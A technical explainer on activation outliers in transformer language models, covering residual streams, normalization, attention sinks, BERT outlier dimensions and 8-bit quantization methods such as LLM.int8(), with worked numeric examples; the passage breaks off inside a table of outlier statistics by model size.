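# Activation outliers in transformers: from a quantization problem to mechanistic explanations

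## Hidden states, attention and 8-bit rounding

Activation outliers are a small number of values inside a transformer, the standard neural network design for large language models, that are tens, hundreds or thousands of times larger than the values around them. Engineers came to care about them while trying to run large models on cheaper hardware. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it needs, but a few very large values make the rounding of all the others less accurate. Simply deleting the large values doesn't work, because the model depends heavily on them. In *LLM.int8()*, Tim Dettmers, Mike Lewis and colleagues (2022) set the outlying coordinates to zero, at most seven out of thousands, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1000 percent. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1 percent. Explaining this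 requires some knowledge of how a transformer stores its numbers, how it moves them between words, and how rounding changes them.

### The hidden state

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states of a text form a table with one row per token and one column per feature dimension. Column 1415, for example, holds every token's value for feature dimension 1415. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which had 512 columns; large models now have thousands. Each entry in the table is called an activation, as are the intermediate values inside a layer.

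The table passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between rows. The feed-forward block, a small network with one hidden layer, works on every row separately. Neither block replaces the table. Each computes an update F and adds it to what was there:

h ← h + F(h)

This step is residual addition, which is why the hidden state is also called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Whatever one block adds stays until another block subtracts it. If an early block adds 1,000 to a coordinate, the 1,000 is still there forty blocks later unless a later block has added roughly −1,000 to the same coordinate.

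After the last layer the model converts each token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how good those probabilities are. Take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average over the N tokens of a test text, flip the sign and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

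A model that always gave equal probability to 12 candidates, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 12. Lower is better. Two perplexities are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into the same kind of tokens. Dettmers and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model that had a perplexity of 12.45 on web text at full precision. A 600 percent increase would raise that to about 87.

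### Normalization, before the block or after it

Adding up dozens of updates lets the numbers drift in size, so transformers rescale them along the way. The original method, LayerNorm, takes one token's row x, subtracts its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, then applies a learned gain γ and a learned offset β to each coordinate:

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that the rescaling does the useful work and the subtraction of the mean is dispensable. Their RMSNorm divides a row of d numbers by its root mean square size and keeps only a learned gain g:

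RMSNorm(x) = g · x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √( (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d )

RMSNorm matched LayerNorm's quality in the original experiments and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent. Meta's Llama models use it, as do many later open models.

RMSNorm returns the same output when a whole row is multiplied by ten, but it does not remove an outlier. For example, the row (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, 60) has a root mean square of almost exactly 30, so RMSNorm without the gain turns it into (0.007, −0.017, 0.023, 2.0). The last entry is still just as large relative to the others, and its size has brought them close to zero. Without the 60, the 0.7 would have become 1.37, nearly sixty times 0.023.

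Where the normalization sits also matters. In the original layout, post-norm, the model adds first and normalizes the sum. In pre-norm it normalizes only the copy that the block reads, and adds the block's output to the untouched original:

post-norm: h ← Norm( h + F(h) )

pre-norm: h ← h + F( Norm(h) )

BERT, the text encoder that Google released in 2018, uses post-norm. Pre-norm took over because it is easier to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that the gradients near the output of a freshly initialized post-norm model are large, so the learning rate has to start tiny and rise slowly. Without this warm-up, a post-norm model translating German to English scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without the warm-up. *The Spike, the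 Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-norm as used by most major language models.

The drawback is that a pre-norm model doesn't rescale the running sum itself until one last normalization just before the prediction. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that pre-norm hidden states can grow exponentially from layer to layer, and describes a newer layout, Peri-LN, that also normalizes each block's output before adding it. Without rescaling, a huge value can persist through the layers of a pre-norm model, but this can't fully explain outliers, because BERT, a post-norm model, has them too.

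### Attention weights sum to one

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel and independently add their results to the hidden state. Each head uses its own learned matrices to turn every token's row into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the query represents the token gathering information, the key represents a token being compared with it, and the value is what the compared token contributes if the two match well.

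For a given token with query q, the head computes a score for each token j by multiplying q with that token's key and dividing by the square root of the vectors' length:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d_k

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / ( exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) )

output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

A final matrix maps the output back to the full width of the hidden state. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets each token's scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token can use information from those after it.

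Two properties of the softmax matter a great deal for outliers. The attention weights always sum to one, and only masked positions get a weight of exactly zero. If a token can see three tokens with scores of 4, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Only the differences between scores count, so three scores of −100 give each token a weight of one third, just as three zeros would. A gap of 10 brings a weight down to about 0.00005, and a larger gap lowers it further, but an exact zero would take an infinite gap, as Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) observe in *Quantizable Transformers*.

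An attention head therefore has to distribute a total weight of one across the tokens, even when none of them is relevant to the current token. Its output is the weighted average of their value vectors, which is close to zero only if those vectors are small or cancel out.

### What 8-bit rounding does to a row

Quantization means storing and multiplying numbers at low precision. *SmoothQuant* (Guangxuan Xiao, Ji Lin and colleagues, 2022) puts the memory needed for a 175-billion-parameter model at 350 gigabytes or more in 16-bit form. Using 8-bit integers can halve that and nearly double the speed of matrix multiplication. The speedup requires 8-bit integers for both the model's fixed weights and the activations, which change with every input. This scheme is called W8A8. Activations are harder to quantize than weights, whose values lie in a narrow and fairly even range.

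The most common recipe is absmax quantization. Find the largest absolute value m in the set of numbers, scale everything so that m lands on 127, and round to the nearest integer. To get back, reverse the scaling:

q = round( 127 · x / m ), and x is recovered as q · m / 127

For the row used above, m is 60 and the scale is 127/60, or about 2.1. A step of one integer therefore corresponds to a change of 60/127, or about 0.47, in the original value.

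| Original value | Integer, with the 60 in the row | Recovered | Integer, without the 60 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0.198 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.47 | −91 | −0.502 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.47 | 127 | 0.700 |
| 60 | 127 | 60 | | |

With the 60 present, 0.2 rounds to zero and 0.7 loses a third of its size. Without the 60, every remaining value is accurate to within 1 percent. Clipping everything beyond 0.7 would preserve that accuracy for the small values, but it would turn the 60 into 0.7. Bondarenko and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error, and with strong outliers there is often no choice of range that keeps both tolerable.

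*SmoothQuant* measures the loss of precision by the number of levels a column effectively has. If the largest value in the column is mᵢ and the largest in the whole table is m, that number is 256 · mᵢ/m, out of 256 available levels. In large language models, outliers are around 100 times larger than most activations, which leaves an ordinary column with two or three levels. In the example, the column's maximum is 0.7 and the table's is 60, which gives almost exactly three levels, the −1, 0 and 1 shown in the table.

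### Why a scale for each row does not help

A per-tensor scale uses one m for the whole table. Per-row scales, which many papers call per-token scales, use a separate m for each token. Per-column scales, or per-channel scales, use a separate m for each feature dimension.

The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found fill columns, meaning that the same few dimensions are large for most tokens. Nearly every row therefore contains its own 60, which makes its scale as coarse as a single scale for the whole table. Per-row scales would solve most of the problem if only one row contained a 60, since only that row would be rounded coarsely. On their 13-billion-parameter model, a single scale raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, and per-row scales still left it at 16.49.

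Per-column scales fit the pattern. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues compared the three kinds of scaling on OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. The 16-bit model scored 69.5 percent. Using one scale for the whole table gave 33.1 percent and per-row scales gave 32.9 percent, both about chance level. Simulated per-column scales gave 69.4 percent.

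Per-column scales would work, but hardware cannot use them efficiently. To multiply the table by a weight matrix, a chip multiplies a row of activations entry by entry with a column of weights and adds up the products. With one scale per row, every product in that sum has the same scale, so the chip can do the entire sum in integers and rescale once at the end. With per-column scales, the scale would change from one product to the next, and the chip would have to rescale inside the sum, which the fast integer routines don't allow.

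### Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks

Research on outliers uses three distinct terms. Dettmers and colleagues define an outlier feature as a feature dimension where values of magnitude 6 or more appear in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 percent of the token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value, at one token and one dimension, that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Guangxuan Xiao, Yuandong Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term attention sink for a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

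In the table, an outlier feature is a column and a massive activation is a single cell. An attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights, which the table does not include. The three are easy to confuse, partly because massive activations and attention sinks often fall on the same tokens. But Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in one of Meta's LLaMA2 models and 25 in another, and none shared a dimension with a massive activation, so an explanation of one phenomenon may not explain another.

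Outlier features and massive activations also affect rounding differently. Per-row scales don't help with an outlier feature because it appears in so many rows, but they would confine the harm from massive activations to the few rows that contain them. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a handful of these values can dominate a shared scale, so that typical values lose their resolution. If the table contains a single value of 2,000, one integer step is worth almost 16, and every entry smaller than about 7.9 in magnitude rounds to zero.

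## Outlier dimensions in BERT and GPT-2, 2019 to 2022

Researchers had made most of the relevant observations before anyone tried to run a 175-billion-parameter model in 8 bits. Some were studying what BERT had learned about grammar, others were studying why its word vectors gave odd similarity scores, and a team at the chip maker Qualcomm was trying to fit it onto small devices. Most used BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and hidden states with 768 dimensions. BERT reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. Every input starts with a classification token, and a separator token marks the end of each passage.

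### Attention to the separator token

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 BERT heads on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token. This token occurs twice per segment, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64 of the total. Attention went more to the classification token in early layers, and to full stops and commas in the last layers.

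Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a no-op that a head falls back on when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, and in that head words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The gradients are also consistent with a no-op, since from layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on BERT's loss. The separator seems not to collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because it would then have to attend broadly to the passage, and more than 90 percent of its attention went to itself and the other separator.

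None of this measures how much such a head adds to the hidden state. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues came closer in 2020 by accounting for the size of the vectors being averaged as well as the attention weights. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reports that special tokens appeared to receive less attention by this measure, as they would if their value vectors were small.

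Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found the same pattern but interpreted it differently. A token that every other token attends to appears as a vertical stripe on a plot of attention weights. Plots with such stripes made up 30 percent of the roughly 400 they labeled by hand. Nearly all the stripes fell on the classification and separator tokens, not on nouns, verbs or negations as they had expected. They thought this attention was useful for comparing two sentences, rather than a no-op.

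They also disabled heads by giving every token equal weight. Accuracy often rose, by up to 1.2 points when they disabled a single head and by 3.2 points on one task when they disabled the whole first layer. They concluded that BERT has more heads than it needs. However, a head with equal weights still adds the average of all the value vectors, so the experiment can't show whether the original heads had no effect.

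### Zeroing two dimensions out of 768

Two years later, an overlapping team reported in *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) that BERT tolerates the removal of many of its weights but breaks when it loses a few particular ones. The LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer has a learned gain and offset for each dimension. The team picked out the dimensions where both values were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381. They loosened the rule for some models, using two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, and a third of the layers for BERT-large.

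To disable a dimension, they set its gain and offset to zero in every layer, which zeroes that coordinate for every token. Disabling BERT-base's two outlier dimensions changed 48 parameters, or 0.00004 percent of the model. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss, full model | Loss, random dimensions zeroed | Loss, outliers zeroed |
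|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity on masked words, so BERT-base's perplexity rose from about 10 to about 93, and RoBERTa's from about 7 to about 2,600. The damaged RoBERTa filled in "dinner" where the missing word was "action" in a description of a film's mix of comedy, action and horror.

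Disabling the two dimensions also lowered the scores of BERT-base models already trained for specific tasks. Accuracy fell by 27.9 points from 84.1 on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the score on a sentence-similarity task fell by 44.1 from 88.8. Disabling dimension 308 caused most of the drop on sentence similarity, while disabling 381 caused most of the drop on judging grammar. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both before the task-specific training, no task's score fell by more than 2.9 points. BERT can evidently learn these tasks without the outliers, even though a model trained with them depends on them.

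Zeroing the same two dimensions in every layer raised BERT-base's loss to 4.53. Zeroing the 24 largest LayerNorm offsets wherever they occurred, along with their gains, raised it to only 3.42, so the size of the offsets alone doesn't explain the damage. Zeroing the outliers in only the last layer had little effect.

ELECTRA, XLNet and the encoder of BART also had similar dimensions. GPT-2 was a partial exception. It is a pre-norm model whose layers don't end in a LayerNorm, so the team zeroed weights in the last feed-forward matrix instead. Disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

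These outlier dimensions are columns in the table of hidden states, and up to 95 percent of token vectors had abnormally large values in them. The outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues defined a year later are also columns in this table, but their definition is based on the model's activations, while that of outlier dimensions is based on its weights.

### Similarity scores that depend on one dimension

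Researchers often compare two words by the cosine similarity of their hidden states u and v, which is a sum over dimensions:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A dimension that is huge in both vectors can dominate their cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured each dimension's share of the similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, and a single dimension supplied 99.6 percent of it. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero. BERT was also sensitive to single dimensions: after one was removed from layer 11, the new similarities explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the old ones.

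Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation largely fixed the problem. Similarities then agreed better with human judgments in almost every layer, so the last layers still held the meanings of words, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that zeroing the dominant dimensions in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions. The large loss that *BERT Busters* reported for XLNet came from a different intervention. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed a dimension throughout the model rather than in one late layer, so every later block received a damaged hidden state.

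The same distinction applies to Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. They ran BERT and RoBERTa unmodified, zeroed the outliers in the resulting vectors, and trained simple classifiers on the modified vectors. Accuracy changed by at most half a point.

### BERT in 8 bits

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) encountered the outliers while working on quantization in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. They converted trained BERT-base models to 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) and tested them on their version of GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. The average score fell from 83.06 to 71.03. The drop came from quantizing the activations, which on its own lowered the score to 70.25. Quantizing only the weights did not lower it (83.23).

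They found the source of the accuracy loss by quantizing all the activations except one kind at a time. With everything quantized, MNLI accuracy was 42.67 percent. It recovered to 82.56 percent when they left the sum of the feed-forward block's output and the hidden state unquantized, but was about 50 percent or lower when they instead left out any of the other activations they tried. In layer 11, a few dimensions of the block's output held very large values, so its range was far wider than the input's and a single quantization scale could not suit both.

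Keeping 36 of the 161 sets of activations at 16 bits, including these sums, restored the average to 82.43. Bondarenko and colleagues also found a compromise between one scale for the whole table and one for each dimension. They sorted the 768 dimensions by range and split them into six groups, each with its own scale. This grouped the outliers together, and the hardware had to rescale six times instead of 768. The average was 82.45 with every activation at 8 bits. Training the model with simulated rounding scored higher, at 83.26, but required labeled data and longer training.

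An appendix to the paper discusses why the outliers exist. In one head of layer 11, most tokens attended to the separator, and a few coordinates of the query and key vectors determined this pattern. Citing Clark and colleagues, the three authors proposed that attending to the separator is useful as a no-op and that the outliers help to produce it. Their evidence was a picture of one head on one input. In 2023 they tested the idea by changing the attention mechanism.

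### LayerNorm, position or token frequency

By then there were three other accounts of where the outliers come from. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva and colleagues attributed them to LayerNorm gains and offsets that are extreme at the same coordinate in layer after layer. This explains the columns, since LayerNorm applies the same gain and offset to every token. It explains the size of the values less well. From layer 4 to layer 9, dimension 381 had the smallest gain of all 768 dimensions (0.26 in layer 9, against an average of 0.83), and a gain that small shrinks a value. Bondarenko and colleagues also saw the outliers in the feed-forward output, before the LayerNorm that follows it, and GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at that point. Kovaleva and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why the outliers emerge.

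Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to position embeddings, the learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to the input to mark each token's position. In their copy of BERT-base, dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6 percent of token vectors, and the same dimension stood out in the embedding for the first position but not in the others. They suggested that LayerNorm then spreads this outlier to every token. In RoBERTa they found outliers in dimensions 77 and 588, the same two as in *BERT Busters*.

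They trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state, and the outliers contributed most. But they measured contribution as weight times value, which favors any dimension with large values, even one that hardly varies with position. In a more direct test, they trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on Wikipedia with and without position embeddings, and only the model with them developed outliers. But the model without them could not tell word order and had a perplexity of 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the other model, so it may have lacked outliers simply because it had learned so little.

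Other evidence suggests that position embeddings are not the immediate source of the outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the relevant input embeddings of a trained BERT, including the position embeddings, the distortion in later layers remained. XLNet also has outliers, though it encodes the distances between tokens instead of adding a vector for each position.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier experiment over five training runs. Disabling both dimensions, 308 and 381, reduced MNLI accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. They also found that values in these dimensions correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data, much more than values in random dimensions do. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also did the most harm. For dimension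 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling it did the most harm near the end of the network.

To test for a cause, they trained three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights on differently prepared text:

| Training text | MNLI, full model | MNLI, most harmful outlier zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
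| Separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Flattening the token frequencies nearly removed the effect. This is a better experiment than the one on position embeddings because the altered model was only about three points worse than the first, although Puccetti and colleagues concede that its lower quality could explain part of the result. In the middle row, making the separator about ten times rarer should have weakened the outliers if frequency alone explained them, but the remaining one became more damaging to remove. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier relies on it more heavily.

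They found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and pointed to the models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens as a possible reason. But they found outliers in a Vision Transformer, where disabling two dimensions cut accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so word-like frequencies can't be the cause of those outliers.

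Position and frequency may both be proxies for whether a model can find a token in almost any text. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant dimensions took unusual values at the first position and at full stops, and Bondarenko and colleagues noticed a link with separators. If heads need harmless tokens to attend to, these are the obvious candidates, and differences in size within an outlier dimension could help heads identify them. Puccetti and colleagues came close to showing this. In an example from layer 10 of BERT, zeroing the outliers removed the vertical stripes of attention, and across 1,500 passages, tokens with larger values in those dimensions tended to receive more attention. But zeroing a coordinate in every layer disturbs the whole network, so the loss of the stripes doesn't prove that the outliers' function is to produce them.

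## LLM.int8(): outlier features found while shrinking large models

By 2022 the largest openly released language models were too big for most people to run. Generating text with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, took eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips at about $15,000 each, according to Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022). In models this large, about 95 percent of the parameters are in the feed-forward matrices and the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and attention outputs. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to store those matrices in 8 bits and use the model without further training. Earlier 8-bit methods usually needed extra training, and researchers had tried them only on models with fewer than 350 million parameters.

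### Where 8-bit inference fails

The team took five models that Meta had trained with its fairseq software and measured their perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, under several kinds of 8-bit rounding:

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, no quantization | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale for the table | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
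| Zeropoint, one scale for the table | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Absmax, one scale per row | 30.93 | 17.08 | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| Absmax, vector-wise scales | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With a single absmax scale, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-bit model a tenth of its size. The failure was more severe in OPT, another family of Meta models. The best earlier 8-bit method matched 16-bit accuracy in the smaller OPT models, but beyond 6.7 billion parameters its accuracy fell to chance.

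At 13 billion parameters, zeropoint quantization gives a perplexity of 13.94, compared with 19.08 for absmax. Absmax centers its range on zero, so if all the large values are positive, the negative half goes mostly unused. Zeropoint quantization shifts the range to run from the smallest value to the largest. For the row (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, 60), that spreads 254 steps over the interval from −0.5 to 60, so each step is worth 0.24 instead of 0.47. The improvement is a clue to the cause, because the shift helps only if the large values lie on one side of zero. In the 13-billion-parameter model, six of the seven outlier features turned out to be always positive or always negative.

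### Separating the outliers from the rest

LLM.int8() has two parts. The first, vector-wise quantization, gives each row of activations its own scale and each column of the weight matrix its own scale too. Every entry of the output is the product of one row and one column, so the chip can add up integers and apply both scales at the end:

output ≈ (m · n / 127²) · Σₖ x̂ₖ ŵₖ

Here m is the largest absolute value in the row, n is the largest in the weight column, and x̂ₖ and ŵₖ are the rounded integers. At 13 billion parameters this gave 16.48, almost the same as row scales alone, because a finer scale for the weights can't help with outliers in the activations.

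The second part, mixed-precision decomposition, uses the fact that the product is a sum over feature dimensions, which the program can split in two. Let O be the set of dimensions in which at least one token has a value of magnitude greater than 6. Those dimensions go through a 16-bit multiplication and the others through an 8-bit one:

output ≈ Σ (k in O) xₖwₖ + (m · n / 127²) · Σ (k not in O) x̂ₖŵₖ

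The scales m and n now depend only on the values that remain in the 8-bit part.

Suppose the same row is multiplied by a weight column of (0.8, −0.2, 0.1, 0.02). The exact product is 0.16 + 0.10 + 0.07 + 1.20 = 1.53. Vector-wise quantization alone turns the row into (0, −1, 1, 127) and the weights into (127, −32, 16, 3). The integer sum is 429, which rescales to 1.28, an error of about a sixth. With decomposition, the 60 exceeds the threshold, so its product with 0.02 stays in 16 bits and contributes 1.20. The other three values have a maximum of 0.7, so they become (36, −91, 127), and their weights become (127, −32, 16). Their integer sum is 9,516, which rescales to 0.330, bringing the total to 1.530.

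At 13 billion parameters the full method scored 12.45, the same as the 32-bit model, and on OPT it matched 16-bit accuracy up to 175 billion parameters. Both parts were necessary. Decomposition with row scales alone was good enough at 13 billion parameters (12.46), but the 125-million-parameter model scored 30.76, compared with 25.83 when the weights also had their own scales. Zeropoint quantization lost its advantage once the outliers were separated out, which suggests that the remaining values are roughly symmetric around zero.

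Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier dimensions, so keeping them in 16 bits added only about 0.1 percent to memory use. BLOOM shrank by a factor of 1.96, enough to fit on a server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards. The largest model such a server could hold in 16 bits was OPT-66B.

LLM.int8() mainly saved memory rather than time. In a benchmark of one feed-forward multiplication, it ran at 0.14 times the 16-bit speed for the smallest model size, 0.86 times at 6.7 billion parameters and 1.81 times at 175 billion. With LLM.int8(), BLOOM took 247 milliseconds to generate one token on three A100 chips, compared with 239 milliseconds for the 16-bit version on eight.

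### How the thresholds were chosen

To study the outliers themselves, Dettmers and colleagues counted a feature as an outlier only if it had values above 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of token positions. They looked at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward matrix.

LLM.int8() set the magnitude threshold at 6 because quantization no longer worsened perplexity once every dimension with a value of 6 or more stayed in 16 bits. It set the other two thresholds so that its smallest model would have exactly one outlier feature. The 117-million-parameter GPT-2 just meets both, with one outlier in 25 percent of its layers and at 6 percent of positions. These cutoffs are practical and have no theoretical basis. The choice matters less in large models, where a dimension was an outlier either in most layers or in none, than in small models, where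 outliers varied by layer and input.

By this definition, the 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in the same 6 of its 4,096 feature dimensions. Values in other dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. The outliers in BERT and GPT-2 had also been concentrated in a few dimensions, but nobody had traced them across a range of model sizes. To rule out a software bug, the team checked ten models trained in three frameworks and ran them in two frameworks.

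However, a fixed cutoff of 6 is unreliable for other models, as Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) reported later the same year in *The case for 4-bit precision*. In OPT, the spread of all the hidden state's values grows in later layers, so the cutoff flags too many dimensions there. They found a better marker in the standard deviation of the weights that produce each dimension, which can be up to 20 times as large for outlier dimensions as for the others. This marker requires no input text, so it gives the same dimensions for every task.

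*GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a 130-billion-parameter model for English and Chinese, reports that up to 30 percent of the model's dimensions can contain outliers, so keeping all of them in 16 bits would defeat the purpose of the decomposition.

### Removing the outliers

In the removal test, the best-known experiment in *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues zeroed these few dimensions and passed the altered hidden states on through the network. This raised perplexity by 600 to 1000 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random dimensions. To measure the effect on attention without letting errors accumulate, they also zeroed the outliers only at the input to one attention block at a time and gave every other layer its normal input. The largest attention weight for each token averaged about 40 percent with the outliers and about 20 percent without them, while removing random dimensions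 lowered it by no more than 0.3 percent. The outliers apparently help heads concentrate on a single token.

The random control shows that the damage depends on which seven dimensions are removed. But randomly chosen dimensions hold small values, so deleting them changes the hidden state much less, and the control can't show whether the damage comes from the outliers' function or their size. The test establishes that the model depends on the outliers, and the attention measurement suggests where, but neither explains what the outliers do for the model.

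Attention also relies on outlier features in small models. In the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, the smallest model tested, removing the single outlier feature reduced the largest attention weight from 45 to 19 percent, a bigger drop than in the 13-billion-parameter model (37 to 16 percent).

### Dettmers's guess about their purpose

Dettmers (2022) offered an explanation in *llm int8 and emergent features*, a blog post he described as a more speculative version of the paper. Before a conference that summer, he had prepared two ways of presenting the work, one about quantization and one about the outliers. After the conference, he compared quantization research to printers, which nobody cares about as long as they work, and he devoted most of the post to the outliers.

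He guessed that a transformer runs two processes side by side, one that builds features describing the input and one that removes irrelevant or noisy features. Removal is easier if a particular dimension is always very large and has the same sign in every layer. In his example, a token's hidden state is (0, 1, −60, 4). A unit in the next layer that gives the third dimension a weight of +1 and the others −1 receives −65. A unit that gives all four a weight of −1 receives 55. A nonlinear function that turns large negative numbers into zero then switches off the first unit and keeps the second. The layer can therefore remove any feature through the sign of one weight.

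This could work in a feed-forward block, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. It is harder to apply to attention, because Dettmers's example uses a softmax across features, while an attention head takes its softmax across tokens, where only differences between scores matter. A coordinate with the same value at every token adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out. An outlier dimension can therefore affect attention only if its value differs between tokens, for example by being larger at the separator or the first word.

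Dettmers mentioned supporting observations that he warned were less robust than the paper's. He wrote that past 6.7 billion parameters, attention becomes very sparse, while the feed-forward layers become so dense that the share of their weights one can delete without serious damage falls from about 30 percent to well below 5 percent. Both changes would be consistent with a model that is better at suppressing noise, but many other things change as a model grows.

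Nobody seems to have tested the guess directly. One test would be to flip the sign of an outlier dimension at the input to a single feed-forward block and check whether inactive units turn on and active ones turn off. The removal experiment doesn't test the guess directly, because removing the outliers would raise perplexity under almost any account in which they matter.

Other researchers have proposed different functions for the outliers. *GLM-130B* speculates that they help a model memorize fixed facts about the world or about language. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) connects them with a preference for frequent tokens. Puccetti and colleagues had found a related correlation with token frequency in BERT. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces outliers to the softmax in attention and describes them as scaling factors that adjust to the context. In its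 experiments, models with a built-in explicit scaling factor did not develop the outliers, and they also trained faster and compressed better.

### Did outliers emerge suddenly at 6.7 billion parameters?

*LLM.int8()* became known for the claim that outlier features abruptly become widespread once a model reaches a certain size. Dettmers and colleagues reported that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected jumps from 65 to 100 percent and the share of token positions from 35 to 75 percent, which they called a phase shift. The table lists the figures for each model from their appendix, in order of perplexity. The last column is the median value of each model's most common outlier.

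| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers | Token positions | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
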